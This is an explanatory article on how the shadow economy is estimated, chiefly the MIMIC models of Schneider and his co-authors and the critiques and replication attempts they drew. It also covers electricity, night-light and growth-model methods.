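The model's input variables also limit how the estimates can be used. Taxes are one of the inputs, so if high-tax countries have large shadow economies in these tables, that pattern comes from the way the estimates were calculated. Medina and Schneider accept this point, which they take from Kirchgässner, and warn against using the estimates to test whether a tax cut would shrink the shadow economy. They also agree that statistically significant coefficients don't show that the calculated variable is the shadow economy, because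 the model already assumes that it is.

Fifteen countries, including Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, weren't in the main estimation. Data on the causes of the shadow economy were available for them, so Medina and Schneider applied the coefficients estimated from other countries.

### Sixty-two percent in Bolivia, seven in Switzerland

The two papers cover nearly the same countries, and the 2019 tables add two years:

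| | 2018 paper | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 158 | 157 |
| Years | 1991–2015 | 1991–2017 |
| Mean of all countries (% of GDP) | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Switzerland | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| United States | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Zimbabwe | 60.6 | 53.9 |
| Georgia | 64.9 | 61.7 |
| Bolivia | 62.3 | 62.9 |

The country figures are averages over the whole period. In the 2019 paper, the average is below 20 percent for the OECD countries, almost 38 percent for Latin America and almost 39 percent for sub-Saharan Africa. The estimates fell in every region, and the average country's shadow economy shrank by 6.8 percentage points between 1991 and 2017.

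These percentages are relative to official GDP, not total production. Bolivia's 62.9 percent means about 63 units of hidden output for every 100 units of official output. If official GDP included none of that hidden output, it would miss about 39 percent of total production. The missing share would be smaller if statisticians had already added some of the hidden output.

Zimbabwe's average fell from 60.6 percent over 25 years in the 2018 paper to 53.9 percent over 27 years in the 2019 paper. The two extra years can't account for the drop, because the yearly estimates add up to 1,515 in the first paper and only 1,455 in the second. Medina and Schneider must therefore have lowered their estimates for years they had already published. The 2019 paper gives two figures for Bulgaria in 2017, 29.6 percent in a chart of European countries and 22.9 percent in the main table. The chart also appears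 in the 2018 paper, which may explain the difference.

These limitations are acceptable in model estimates, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places. The main table doesn't give margins of error. The summary table gives a standard deviation beside each country's average, but this measures how much the estimate varied from year to year, not its possible error.

Medina and Schneider also checked their ranking with predictive mean matching, which they used to extend survey-based estimates from 49 countries to the rest. They identified similar countries with a regression on variables such as corruption, regulation, self-employment and education, then gave each country without a survey the estimate of a randomly chosen similar country that had one. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The rank correlation with the MIMIC results was 0.61. When they sorted countries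 into three bands (below 20 percent, 20 to 40 percent and above 40 percent), both methods put a little over 60 percent of countries in the same band. This agreement is moderate, and it is partly due to both methods relying on measures of corruption and the quality of government.

The headline figures also include things that Medina and Schneider don't regard as part of the shadow economy. High taxes encourage hidden trade, but they also encourage people to paint their own houses or get a neighbour to help, and the model can't separate the two. The figures include smuggling too, and the materials that hidden businesses buy legally. Those materials are inputs, so they don't belong in value added.

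For Germany, Medina and Schneider start from an average shadow economy of 9.37 percent of GDP in 2009–2015. They subtract 1.79 percentage points for legally bought materials, 0.69 for illegal activities and 0.86 for do-it-yourself work and neighbours' help, which leaves about 6 percent. The same method reduces Estonia's figure from 24.9 to 16.2 percent. In both countries about 65 percent of the original figure remains, so they multiply other countries' figures by 0.65. They label the breakdown "rough estimates!", and two European countries are weak evidence for how much to adjust the figures for Mali or Mexico. The published means of 31.9 and 30.9 percent are unadjusted, and the same factor would reduce them to about 20 percent.

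### The 2026 figures

Schneider still publishes estimates every year, mostly for rich countries. For Germany he works with the Institute for Applied Economic Research in Tübingen (IAW). They put the German shadow economy at €510 billion in 2025 and expect €538 billion in 2026, or 11.6 percent of GDP, according to Forbes' *Njemačka siva ekonomija premašila 500 milijardi eura* (2026). That is slightly below their average for 20 industrial countries. Among them, Greece has the highest share at 21.6 percent, followed by Italy at 21, and Switzerland has the lowest at 5.3.

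Germany's share was 10.4 percent in 2017 in the world table. IAW's *Substantial increase in shadow economy in 2023 due to unfavorable economic development* forecast a rise from 9.4 to 10.2 percent for 2023. Antena 3's *Economia „la negru” a explodat în Germania* reports that the share has grown by 2.4 percentage points since 2021, three times the average rise in the countries compared. The long decline in the world tables has therefore reversed, at least in Germany.

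The 2026 figure is a forecast based on other forecasts, which IAW's *Shadow economy to continue slight upward trend in 2026* lists as GDP growth of 1.2 percent, 2.9 million unemployed and inflation of 2 percent. The study attributes €9.5 billion of the increase to the weak economy and higher unemployment, and €2.4 billion to a higher minimum wage and a higher earnings limit for small part-time jobs. The estimate rises because the shadow economy's supposed causes are expected to grow, not because anyone has measured additional hidden work.

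Schneider estimates Austria's shadow economy in much the same way. Kurier's *Österreichs Schattenwirtschaft wächst heuer weiter* (2026) reports a shadow economy of €40.08 billion in 2025, or 7.8 percent of GDP. For 2026, Schneider subtracts an amount because the government no longer lets inflation push people into higher tax brackets, and adds another because at least €7 billion of budget savings will leave people looking for other income. His resulting estimate is €41.96 billion, or 7.91 percent of GDP.

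Schneider also commissions an annual survey. News.at's *2026 wurde wieder mehr gepfuscht* (2026) reports that 25 percent of Austrians said they had bought services without an invoice in the past year, up from 20 percent in both 2024 and 2025. The estimate published with the survey was still €41.96 billion, exactly as forecast. However, the survey counts buyers rather than spending, so there could be a quarter more buyers who each spend less.

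### A country mean is not a share of world output

The mean of 30.9 percent is an unweighted average of 157 countries' percentages. The Comoros count as much as China, so the mean does not measure the share of the world economy that is hidden.

Weighting countries by GDP can change the average estimate a lot. The 2019 paper puts the shadow economy in 2017 at 5.7 percent of GDP in the United States and 55.8 percent in Bolivia. The unweighted average of the two is about 31 percent, close to the mean for the whole world. But American GDP was about $19.5 trillion that year and Bolivia's was under $0.04 trillion, so if both estimates are right, the two shadow economies together equal 5.8 percent of the countries' combined GDP.

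The same calculation for nine large economies uses the percentages from the 2019 paper and rounded GDP at market exchange rates:

| Country | Shadow economy, 2017 (% of GDP) | GDP ($ trillion) | Shadow economy ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.7 | 19.5 | 1.11 |
| China | 11.1 | 12.3 | 1.37 |
| Japan | 10.8 | 4.9 | 0.53 |
| Germany | 10.4 | 3.7 | 0.38 |
| India | 18.5 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
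| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| France | 11.7 | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| Brazil | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.71 |
| Italy | 19.8 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Together | | 52.5 | 5.55 |

The simple mean of the nine percentages is 14.6, and the mean weighted by GDP is 10.6 (5.55 ÷ 52.5). These countries produced almost two-thirds of world output, which was about $81 trillion. If the shadow economy averaged 20 percent of GDP in the rest of the world, the global share would be about 14 percent, and if it averaged 30 percent, about 17. These global shares are below the mean of 30.9 mostly because they are weighted by GDP. The shadow economy also shrank over the period, so the mean for 2017 alone would be somewhat below 30.9.

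China affects this result most, and Medina and Schneider advise treating its figure with caution because the model may capture only part of the hidden activity in a partly planned economy. If China's true figure were 25 percent, the share for the nine countries would rise from 10.6 to almost 14 percent. Weighting by purchasing power instead of exchange rates would also raise the share somewhat, since China, India and Brazil would count for more. The 0.65 adjustment would reduce the share from 10.6 to about 7 percent.

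The familiar range of "10 to 30 percent" mixes these two kinds of number. The lower end is typical of large rich economies such as Germany, Japan and France, and is also roughly what the nine-country calculation gives. The upper end is the unweighted mean of all countries, most of which are poor or middle-income. The range is therefore not a margin of error around one worldwide figure, nor does it give the plausible values for any one country. The United States, the largest economy, is below the range in every year of the 2019 table, at 5.7 to 9.5 percent.

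## Attempts to replicate the MIMIC estimates, and the replies

Nobody can check a MIMIC estimate against the true size of the shadow economy, but other economists can repeat the calculation from the same data and see how much the result changes when they alter one of the choices behind it. Several have tried since 1988. The results usually changed a lot, and some attempts failed to reproduce the published figures.

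### The early models

Frey and Weck-Hannemann published enough detail about their model of 17 OECD countries for others to repeat the work, and Christof Helberger and Helmut Knepel did so in 1988. They called the approach "basically meaningful and intellectually fascinating", Feige reports, but small changes to the list of countries, the years or the index made the results very unstable. They also doubted that the latent variable was the shadow economy. They thought it might equally be the growth of the welfare state, which is plausible, since taxes rise with public spending whether or not anyone works off the books. (Feige had his own history with this model. He had turned the original paper down for a conference volume, partly because its most significant variable, people's willingness to pay tax, came from a source he considered completely unreliable.)

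David Giles and Lindsay Tedds applied the MIMIC model to Canada in a 2002 book. Trevor Breusch, who also criticized the Australian cash estimate, re-ran their work three years later. By Feige's account, Breusch got radically different estimates after minor changes to the starting values, the guesses from which the software begins its search for the best coefficients. A sound search should reach the same coefficients from any starting values. The Canadian series' movement over time came essentially from one variable. Its level came from a separate cash model in which many sets of coefficients fitted the data equally well, and the software had reported one of them. Breusch called the level "a mirage". Tedds and Giles acknowledged the shortcomings and agreed that these made the book's specific results on the size and form of the underground economy "ineffectual".

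Breusch's *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models* (2005) also examined two of Schneider's studies, one of Italy with Roberto Dell'Anno and one of 17 Asia-Pacific countries with Christopher Bajada. Without the authors' help, Breusch had to work out many of the steps himself. He found that they had transformed the data in ways their papers didn't mention, and warned that such transformations make results depend on the units of measurement, as they had in Australia. He concluded that the method is "unfit for the purpose". Dell'Anno and Schneider replied in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models* (2006) that the method is "still one of the best approaches". Much of the argument since has been about the one coefficient that the researcher fixes by hand.

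### A sign chosen in advance

In the Italian study, Dell'Anno and Schneider fixed the coefficient on real GDP at −1, which means official GDP falls when the shadow economy grows.

Suppose the data show that GDP falls by 0.2 when the tax burden rises by one unit. In a MIMIC model, taxes can affect GDP only through the shadow economy, so two coefficients have to multiply to −0.2:

(effect of taxes on the shadow economy) × (effect of the shadow economy on GDP) = −0.2

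If the researcher fixes the shadow economy's effect on GDP at −1, the effect of taxes is +0.2, and higher taxes enlarge the shadow economy. Fixing it at +1 changes the effect of taxes to −0.2, so that higher taxes shrink the shadow economy, and the model fits the data equally well. The choice also determines the trend, because reversing the sign of every coefficient turns a rising index into a falling one.

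Nobody disputes the mathematics. According to Feige, Dell'Anno's 2003 working paper, *Estimating the Shadow Economy in Italy*, stated that the signs of the causes depend on the researcher's choice, but the published version with Schneider left this out. In their 2006 reply, Dell'Anno and Schneider defended −1 by arguing that +1 leads to the absurd result that higher taxes reduce hidden work. Schneider's *Comment on Feige's Paper* (2016) adds that official output falls because hidden work draws labour away from official firms. It also points out that models which fix the coefficient on cash at +1 give the same signs for taxes and regulation.

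Theory is a reasonable basis for choosing the sign the model requires. But if the researcher picks the sign that makes taxes increase the shadow economy, the model can't then provide evidence that they do. Feige also disputes the theory, citing models of tax evasion in which a higher tax rate has an ambiguous effect on evasion or even reduces it. (Those models mostly deal with how much of a given income people declare, so they don't settle whether high taxes push work underground.) He also found a passage in which Schneider says that 40 to 50 percent of shadow activity complements the official economy and adds to GDP, which would favour +1. Feige lists eleven models in which Schneider and his co-authors fixed the coefficient on GDP or its growth, using −1 in nine and +1 in two.

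Schneider's point about cash is a better defence. Few people would dispute that hidden trade raises the demand for cash, and fixing the coefficient on cash leaves the one on GDP free, so the data can contradict the theory. This happened in two versions of Medina and Schneider's 2019 model, where growth had a positive coefficient. Fixing that coefficient at −1 in those versions would have reversed all the other signs.

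### Where the benchmarks came from

Feige (2016), in *Professor Schneider's Shadow Economy*, calculated that outside benchmarks accounted for more than 98 percent of the variation in a table of estimates for 162 countries that Schneider published in 2010 with Andreas Buehn and Claudio Montenegro. The MIMIC index accounted for less than 2 percent. Comparisons between countries in the table therefore depend almost entirely on the benchmarks. The table covers only nine years, and shadow economies differ much more between countries than they change in nine years, so the index would matter more in a study of one country over time.

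Schneider and his co-authors say that the benchmarks came from currency-demand studies. Feige spent years asking which ones, and in January 2013 Schneider sent him a 165-page document. Feige writes that it identified no original cash model and that more than half of its references were to Schneider's own work. Schneider sent a shorter document on 27 countries that June. For Cameroon, it cited a 2009 paper as the source of a figure Schneider had already published in 2004. For Serbia, it cited a study that had used household taxes rather than cash and had put the shadow economy at 19 percent in 2001. Schneider's starting value for Serbia was 36.4 percent, and using 19 instead would cut all the Serbian figures almost in half.

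Schneider says the charge of poor documentation is "absolutely not true". He lists what he and Buehn sent, including data, descriptions of the variables, program code and sources for the benchmarks, and says that none of those sources were his own. Feige agrees that Buehn sent him raw data in 2012. The remaining dispute is about how Schneider and Buehn transformed the data and where the benchmarks came from. Breusch similarly said in 2006 that a table of 145 countries was impossible to reconstruct from the published papers.

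Schneider also criticises Feige's comparison figures, which come from national statistical offices and are mostly far lower than Schneider's own. Feige got many of them through personal correspondence, so readers can't check them either. The figure for Russia doubles from 11.9 percent of GDP in 1998 to 24.8 percent in 2000, and Hungary's is exactly 16.0 percent for eight straight years. These criticisms are fair, but they don't make the world table reproducible.

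Schneider's main example is Serbia, where the statistical office's figure for 2003 was 14.6 percent. He and his colleagues got 30.1 percent for 2010 with a MIMIC model, 23.6 percent for the same year from household tax data, and 21.0 percent for 2012 from a survey. All three are well above the official figure, as he says. But he also gives his estimates a margin of error of plus or minus 15 percent, which would put the MIMIC figure between about 25.6 and 34.6 percent, above both of the other estimates. Feige traced the margin to a 2013 book that doesn't explain how it was calculated. For Serbia, at least, the margin looks too narrow. FREN's *Shadow economy in Serbia* (2024) puts the range of earlier estimates at 11.7 to 41.4 percent, depending on method and coverage.

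### Income affects cash directly

A MIMIC model assumes that the causes affect the indicators only through the shadow economy. This is hard to believe when GDP per head is a cause and cash is an indicator, because income affects how people pay whether or not they evade tax. If people in richer countries use less cash simply because they have bank cards, the model will treat this as evidence of a smaller shadow economy, since it has no direct path from income to cash. Feige notes that some of Schneider's models even use the same variable as both a cause and an indicator.

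Calibration makes the final estimate rely on two contradictory assumptions about how income affects cash. In the currency-demand equation that supplies the benchmark, income affects cash directly, and the hidden part is what remains after allowing for that effect. But in the MIMIC model, income has no direct effect on cash. The American economists Joel Slemrod and Caroline Weber made this objection in 2012, and Feige quotes their conclusion that benchmarking makes the estimates "nearly impossible to interpret".

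A researcher could add direct effects to the model, but it would then have more coefficients to estimate, and the indicators would provide less information about the shadow economy.

### The world table that changed direction

In the first version of the 2010 table, nearly all of the 162 shadow economies grew between 1999 and 2007. Soon afterwards, Schneider, Buehn and Montenegro issued a revised version with the same title, models and coefficients, in which nearly all of the shadow economies shrank. They attributed the change to "a serious calibration error (sign switch)".

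Feige compared the two versions and found that, for every country and year, the average of the old and new estimates is exactly the country's benchmark for 2000. For example, if the benchmark is 34 percent and the old estimate for 2007 was 37.4 percent, the new one is 30.6 percent.

In his 2016 comment, Schneider explained that the mistake was in an Excel file, which multiplied the coefficient on unemployment by −1. Unemployment fell in most countries over the period, which should have reduced the estimates. He regretted the error and said that he and Buehn had corrected it as soon as they noticed it.

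Feige replies that this can't be what happened. In the model for 98 developing countries, unemployment had a coefficient of zero, so the authors left it out of the index, yet the estimates for those countries also reversed. Schneider himself says that unemployment was not statistically significant in three of the seven versions of the model. Even where the index included unemployment, correcting the sign of that one variable would produce an exact mirror image only if the other variables contributed nothing to the change.

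Feige also noticed a new phrase in a footnote to the revised paper, which mentions that the authors added a positive constant to bring the index into the positive range. They don't give its size. The constant matters because the calibration formula divides each year's index by the index for the base year, and this reverses the trend if the index is negative. Suppose the index falls from −2.0 to −2.2, which should mean a smaller shadow economy. But −2.2 ÷ −2.0 is 1.1, so the formula shows growth of 10 percent. Adding a constant corrects the direction, but the size of the fall then depends on the constant:

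| Constant added | Index in 2000 | Index in 2007 | Estimate for 2007 with a benchmark of 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −2.2 | 37.4% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20.4% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 30.6% |
| 12 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 33.3% |

With these invented numbers, a constant of 4 gives the exact mirror image of the series without a constant. The original error may have been applying the formula to a negative index. This is only a guess, and it would require a different constant for each country. If it is right, the revised table gets the direction right, but the speed of the decline is still arbitrary.

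In 2016 Marie-Astrid Maenhout tried to replicate the part of the revised table that covers 25 high-income countries, using the data Buehn had given Feige. Feige reports that Maenhout couldn't reproduce three of the eight variables from their stated sources, so she used Buehn's figures for those. Most of her coefficients had the same signs as the published ones, but higher taxes were associated with a smaller shadow economy. Business freedom, the most important variable in the paper, was the least important in her results. She then applied Schneider's benchmarks and got negative estimates of the shadow economy for seven countries in 2006, including −242 percent of GDP for Australia and −257 percent for Canada.

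A shadow economy can't be smaller than zero, but the formula gives a negative result whenever the index changes sign after the base year, and a huge one if the index was close to zero in the base year. Maenhout's figures therefore show that the published instructions leave out something essential, not that the published figures are wrong. The unspecified constant is an obvious candidate for what is missing.

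Both versions of the world table remained in circulation. One chapter of a 2013 book by Schneider and Dominik Enste has rising estimates for 151 countries and falling estimates for 88. The average shadow economy also shrinks in Medina and Schneider's later tables, but these cover more years and use a different set of variables, so the 2010 error doesn't directly discredit them. Still, the pace of decline in any series that uses the ratio formula depends on where the researcher sets the index's zero point.

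### Using the estimates as data

Other researchers have used Schneider's estimates in regressions to study how the shadow economy relates to corruption, education, religion, pollution, intelligence and much else. Slemrod and Weber argue that such regressions can't identify causes, even when the results look reasonable.

Suppose a researcher finds that countries with more internet users have smaller shadow economies. Rich countries have more internet users, and GDP per head reduces the estimate in the MIMIC model, so internet use and the estimate would be correlated even if the internet had no effect on hidden work. Controlling for income wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the differences between countries come from the benchmarks. The regression might show only that internet use is correlated with whatever made an earlier cash estimate high or low.

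The number of studies that use the estimates is therefore poor evidence that the estimates are right.

### Correcting for double counting

Schneider has revised his estimates in response to the objection that they include things outside the shadow economy. In his 2016 comment, he suggested deducting about 20 percent for legally bought materials. Schneider (2017), in *Implausible Large Differences in the Sizes of Underground Economies*, deducted 35 percent to cover illegal activity and unpaid work as well, and applied this to 31 European countries. His breakdown for Germany had changed between the two papers:

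| Share of the German MIMIC estimate | 2016 comment (for 2005) | 2017 paper (for 2009–2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought materials | 19–25% | 19.1% |
| Illegal activities | 27–30% | 7.4% |
| Do-it-yourself work and neighbours' help | not listed | 9.2% |
| Hidden work already in official GDP | 6–12% | not listed |
| Total | 52–67% | 35.7% |

Feige asked why Schneider had deducted only 20 percent when his own table supported a deduction of 50 percent or more. The 2017 paper deducted more than 20 percent but still less than 50. The increase came mainly from adding unpaid work, while the share for illegal activity was cut by about three-quarters.

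The starting figure for Germany is even less stable. In 2017 Schneider started from an average of 16.2 percent of GDP for 2009–2015 and arrived at 10.4 percent after the correction. A year later, Medina and Schneider started from 9.37 percent for the same years, which is lower than the earlier paper's corrected figure. The shares for materials, illegal activity and unpaid work are almost identical in both papers, so Medina and Schneider seem to have applied fixed percentages to a new total without measuring the components again.

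The correction deals with a real problem, and Schneider says it brings his estimates close to several recent surveys. But multiplying all the figures by 0.65 doesn't alter the ranking of countries or the percentage change over time. It also moves some estimates further from the official ones. Slovakia's MIMIC figure for 2011–2012 was 15.7 percent, almost the same as the statistical office's 15.6, and the correction reduces it to 10.2. In a table of eight African countries, five of the corrected figures appear to be in the wrong rows. Benin's 49 percent becomes 18.2, for example, although 65 percent of 49 is about 32.

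### The hybrid model

Dybka, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2017), in *Currency demand and MIMIC models*, proposed a hybrid calibration that takes the average and variance of the series from a single currency demand equation. This replaces benchmarks of uncertain origin with an explicit calculation that others can repeat, and it avoids the problem of dividing by a base-year index. It doesn't determine the sign on its own, because flipping a series around its average leaves the average and variance unchanged.

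The hybrid still takes its level from the cash equation, however. In another paper, *Measuring the model uncertainty of shadow economy estimates*, Dybka, Olesiński and colleagues found that the choice of variables in that equation can change a country's estimate materially, and by more in some countries than in others. A single margin of error for the whole table, such as Schneider's 15 percent, is therefore inappropriate. Król and Torój (2025), in *Is panel Currency Demand equation homogeneous*, question whether one cash equation can describe every country, as the hybrid assumes. The equation is also difficult to apply in the euro area, where national figures for cash in circulation have been inaccurate since 2002.

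### Calibrating with two outside estimates

The most detailed attempt to repair the method comes from Dell'Anno, who had defended it with Schneider in 2006. *Measuring the unobservable* (Dell'Anno 2022) tests it on 1,200 data sets from simulated economies, where the true size of the informal sector is known. It compares the usual estimation method with partial least squares, an algorithm that rescales the index at every step. The usual method reached no answer in about 40 percent of the models. Partial least squares always reached one, but where both methods worked, it was somewhat less accurate than the usual method.

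The new algorithm doesn't determine the scale of the index either, so Dell'Anno still calibrates it with outside estimates. He recommends using at least two, for different years, because one can fix only the level of the series. A second can also fix whether the series rises or falls and how steeply, so the researcher no longer has to choose the sign.

Suppose the index is 0.2 in one year and 0.5 in another, and the outside estimates for those years are 14.0 and 13.4 percent of GDP. The line through the two points is

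shadow economy = 14.4 − 2 × index

and a later year with an index of 1.0 gets an estimate of 12.4 percent. But if the second outside estimate is 14.6 instead of 13.4, the line slopes upwards and the later year gets 15.6 percent. A difference of 1.2 percentage points in one outside estimate has reversed the trend, and few estimates of hidden activity are that precise. Dell'Anno finds that the results improve when the two years are further apart. Even with three outside estimates, he says, the confidence intervals are too wide to be of practical use.

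Dell'Anno's simulations also can't show whether real shadow economies behave as the model assumes, because he generated the data with a MIMIC-type model. Partial least squares doesn't solve the problem of income affecting cash directly, because it can't estimate a version of the model that allows for such effects. When Dell'Anno estimated that version with the usual method, it was less accurate than the simple one.

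Dell'Anno considers the statistical offices' own estimates of hidden production the most reliable available, and the best choice for the two outside values. He shares some of Schneider's complaints about them, namely that they appear late, differ between countries and don't go through outside peer review. He would use MIMIC models to fill in the years and sectors that the official estimates don't cover. This use of the method is more modest and easier to defend, but a series calibrated this way takes its level from hidden production that statisticians have already estimated, usually to add it to GDP, so it can't measure how much they have missed.

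## Estimates from electricity, night lights and growth models

A workshop that keeps no books still uses electricity, which the power company meters. In the 1990s this let economists study hidden trade in the former communist countries, where domestic cash was a poor guide because people used so much foreign currency.

### Ukraine's missing half

Kaufmann and Kaliberda (1996), in *Integrating the Unofficial Economy into the Dynamics of Post-Socialist Economies*, start from the observation that electricity use and total output usually grow at about the same rate, meaning an elasticity of about one. If this holds, the change in total output can be estimated from electricity use and the change in recorded output from official GDP. The difference between the two is the change in hidden output.

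Growth rates can't give a level on their own, so the method also needs a starting share. For the Soviet republics, Kaufmann and Kaliberda assumed that 12 percent of total output was hidden in 1989, based on earlier estimates of roughly 10 to 15 percent. Over the next five years Ukraine's electricity use fell by a quarter and its official GDP by more than half:

| Year | Total output (from electricity) | Official GDP | Hidden output | Hidden share |
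|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 100 | 88.0 | 12.0 | 12% |
| 1990 | 100 | 84.5 | 15.5 | 16% |
| 1991 | 97.8 | 73.2 | 24.6 | 25% |
| 1992 | 91.7 | 60.4 | 31.3 | 34% |
| 1993 | 84.6 | 51.4 | 33.2 | 39% |
| 1994 | 74.7 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 48% |

(The published share for 1994 differs, at 48.5 percent, because the paper's tables disagree slightly about total output.) The same method gave 1994 shares ranging from about 10 percent in Uzbekistan to over 50 percent in Azerbaijan and Georgia. Surveys of private firms in Ukraine between 1993 and 1995 put the unofficial share of their activity at 47 to 59 percent. This lends some support to the Ukrainian figure, although state firms reported a smaller unofficial share.

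Kaufmann and Kaliberda define unofficial activity as value added that a firm or person deliberately misreports. Much of it took place inside large state enterprises that recorded only part of what they made, though anyone who worked there could see all of it.

### A half-empty factory

Electricity use can also fall more slowly than output when there is no hidden production. Suppose a factory uses 40 units of electricity for heating and lighting and 60 for its machines. If output halves from 100 to 50, the machines need only 30 units, so electricity use falls from 100 to 70. The method then estimates total output at 70 and counts 20 of it, or 29 percent, as hidden production, even if the true figure is zero.

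Kaufmann and Kaliberda knew about this problem, and about households switching from gas to electric heating. But they expected more efficient machinery, higher electricity prices, the decline of heavy industry and unreported electricity use to outweigh both, making their estimates too low, if anything. To check, they tried an elasticity of 0.9 for central and eastern Europe and 1.15 for most of the former Soviet Union, where energy prices had risen less. In a third version, they assumed changes of 5 percent in overall efficiency. Ukraine's estimated hidden share in 1994 was still at least 44 percent. These adjustments are small, though, for economies that were losing whole industries.

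Feige and Urban, in *Estimating the Size and Growth of Unrecorded Economic Activity in Transition Countries*, repeated the calculation with revised data and extended it to 25 countries and to 2001. With the original starting values, the estimated hidden economy was negative in ten countries in at least some years. In Poland, for example, official GDP grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year between 1989 and 2001, while total output, as estimated from electricity, shrank by 0.7 percent a year. If official output starts at 84.3 and hidden output at 15.7, then after twelve years at those rates official output is about 109 and total output about 92, which makes hidden output −17. Poland had presumably learned to produce more with less electricity.

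The starting share makes little difference in Ukraine, because official GDP fell so far. Starting from 8 percent instead of 12 gives a hidden share of about 46 percent in 1994, and starting from 16 gives about 50. The starting share matters much more in countries where electricity and GDP moved closely together, and nobody knows what it should be. For Estonia in 1989, a study based on surveys of Soviet émigrés suggested 22.1 percent, and one based on Soviet family budgets suggested 1.5. The higher starting values remove most of the negative estimates in the former Soviet Union, but not those for Poland, Romania and Slovakia.

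Yair Eilat and Clifford Zinnes used a regression to remove the effects of electricity prices, industry's share of GDP and the private sector's share from electricity growth, and treated the remainder as growth in total output. Feige and Urban couldn't reproduce the published coefficients, and Eilat confirmed that they contained typographical errors. The price effect was printed as −0.25, but the correct figure was about a tenth of that. When Feige and Urban extended the regression to all 25 countries and to 2001, none of the three variables was statistically significant, which left little evidence to support the correction.

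They also compared the electricity estimates with the amounts that statistical offices had added to GDP for hidden activity. The two were close for Armenia, at around 20 percent of total output, but far apart for Ukraine in 1999, where the electricity estimate was 57 percent and the official one 17 percent. Official GDP already included the 17 percent, so taken literally, the electricity estimate means that Ukraine produced 2.3 times its published GDP.

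Feige and Urban concluded that the method can't measure the size of the hidden economy, but they still hoped to use its growth rates. They found that when recorded output fell by a dollar, hidden output rose by 34 to 38 cents. People may plausibly have been moving from recorded to hidden activity, but the calculation partly guarantees this result, because hidden output is total output minus recorded output. Any error that makes recorded output too low therefore makes hidden output too high. In *Measuring Underground (Unobserved, Non-Observed, Unrecorded) Economies in Transition Countries* (2008), they added monetary estimates to the comparison and found that the different methods' estimates did not converge. They judged estimates of the unrecorded economy too unreliable for studies of the transition.

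### Household meters

Mária Lackó objected to using total electricity because it depends heavily on industry. In *Electricity Intensity and Hidden Economy in Post-Socialist Countries*, she compared 18 economies and found that recorded changes in economic structure explained changes in electricity use per unit of GDP better than hidden activity did. Her alternative, which *Hidden Economy* (Lackó, 2000) applies to 20 countries, uses only household electricity. Much hidden work in eastern Europe took place at home, and closing a steelworks affects household electricity use less than it affects the national total.

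Lackó's method resembles Tanzi's cash regression, with electricity in place of banknotes. She regressed household electricity use on ordinary influences such as consumption, price, length of the heating season and use of other fuels. She also included taxes, welfare spending and the number of people without official jobs, and attributed the electricity associated with these to hidden work. To convert that electricity into output, she took the GDP supported by each unit from an existing estimate for a market economy.

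Lackó found that the hidden economy grew in all the post-socialist countries at the start of the transition. It then declined in central and eastern Europe but stagnated or kept growing in most of the former Soviet Union. The estimates leave out hidden production on business premises. They may also include some electricity that isn't used for production, because people without jobs spend more time at home and use more lighting there.

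### Night lights

GDP is least reliable where much activity is hidden. To keep its errors out of the MIMIC model, Medina and Schneider removed GDP per head from the causes and replaced GDP growth among the indicators with satellite measurements of the brightness of a country's lights at night. They took the idea from Vernon Henderson, Adam Storeygard and David Weil, who used night lights in 2012 to improve growth estimates for countries with weak statistics.

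Night-light data don't depend on what firms tell the statistical office, but they can't separate hidden output from recorded output. If a tailor leaves a registered shop and does the same work in an unregistered one, official GDP may fall while the lights stay the same. A larger shadow economy should therefore reduce official growth more clearly than it reduces brightness, and it isn't obvious whether the model should link a larger shadow economy to brighter or dimmer lights.

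A larger shadow economy is associated with dimmer night lights in all six versions of the model for developing countries, but with brighter lights in five of the six versions for 24 advanced countries. In all six advanced-country versions, higher unemployment is also associated with a smaller shadow economy, the opposite of what the theory predicts. For the advanced countries, it is therefore hard to accept Medina and Schneider's claim that their results are robust to the use of lights.

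A researcher could instead apply the electricity method to night lights, subtracting official growth from growth in brightness. The difference would include new street lamps as well as hidden production.

### Hidden labour in a growth model

Growth models don't look for a trace of hidden production at all. They calculate how much of it a household would choose. In a simplified version of the model that Ceyhun Elgin and Oguz Oztunali published in 2012, a household divides its labour between a recorded sector, which pays tax, and a hidden one, which does not:

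recorded output: Y_R = A × K^α × N_R^(1−α)

hidden output: Y_H = B × N_H^γ

K is capital, N_R and N_H are the labour in each sector, A and B are their productivity, and α and γ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. The household moves labour between the sectors until an extra hour earns the same after tax in both. With a tax rate of τ, this gives

Y_H/Y_R = [(1−τ)(1−α)/γ] × N_H/N_R

A higher tax pushes labour into the hidden sector. More capital makes recorded work pay better and draws labour back.

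Official data cover taxes, capital and total employment, but B cannot be observed. *Unveiling the Informal Economy* (Yao 2024), an IMF working paper, points out that models of this kind have to take the size of the hidden economy in a base year from another study. Suppose that study gives 30 percent of recorded output, with α at 0.4, γ at 0.5 and a tax rate of 20 percent. The formula then puts about 24 of every 100 workers in the hidden sector, and that share determines B. If the tax rate rises to 25 percent and nothing else changes, the hidden economy grows to 32.2 percent of recorded output. As with MIMIC, the level comes from the outside study, and the effect of taxes is an assumption of the model.

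The World Bank's database on informality, compiled by Elgin, Ayhan Kose, Franziska Ohnsorge and Shu Yu, includes estimates from this type of model and a separate MIMIC series. Both put informal output at roughly a third of GDP in developing economies and closer to a fifth in advanced ones. This agreement is weak evidence that the level is right, because both series need outside estimates to set it. For a worldwide model in 2012, the obvious source was Schneider's tables, and a model calibrated to them will match their average in the base year regardless of its equations. The two series are more independent in their changes over time, although both methods use taxes and GDP.

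### A survey instead of a benchmark

Yao uses the World Bank's surveys of registered firms, which ask whether they compete against unregistered or informal firms, and so doesn't need an outside estimate of the shadow economy's level. Yao weights the answers by employment, so the result is the share of workers whose employers report such competition. This doesn't measure the shadow economy's share of GDP, since several registered firms could report competition from the same small informal business.

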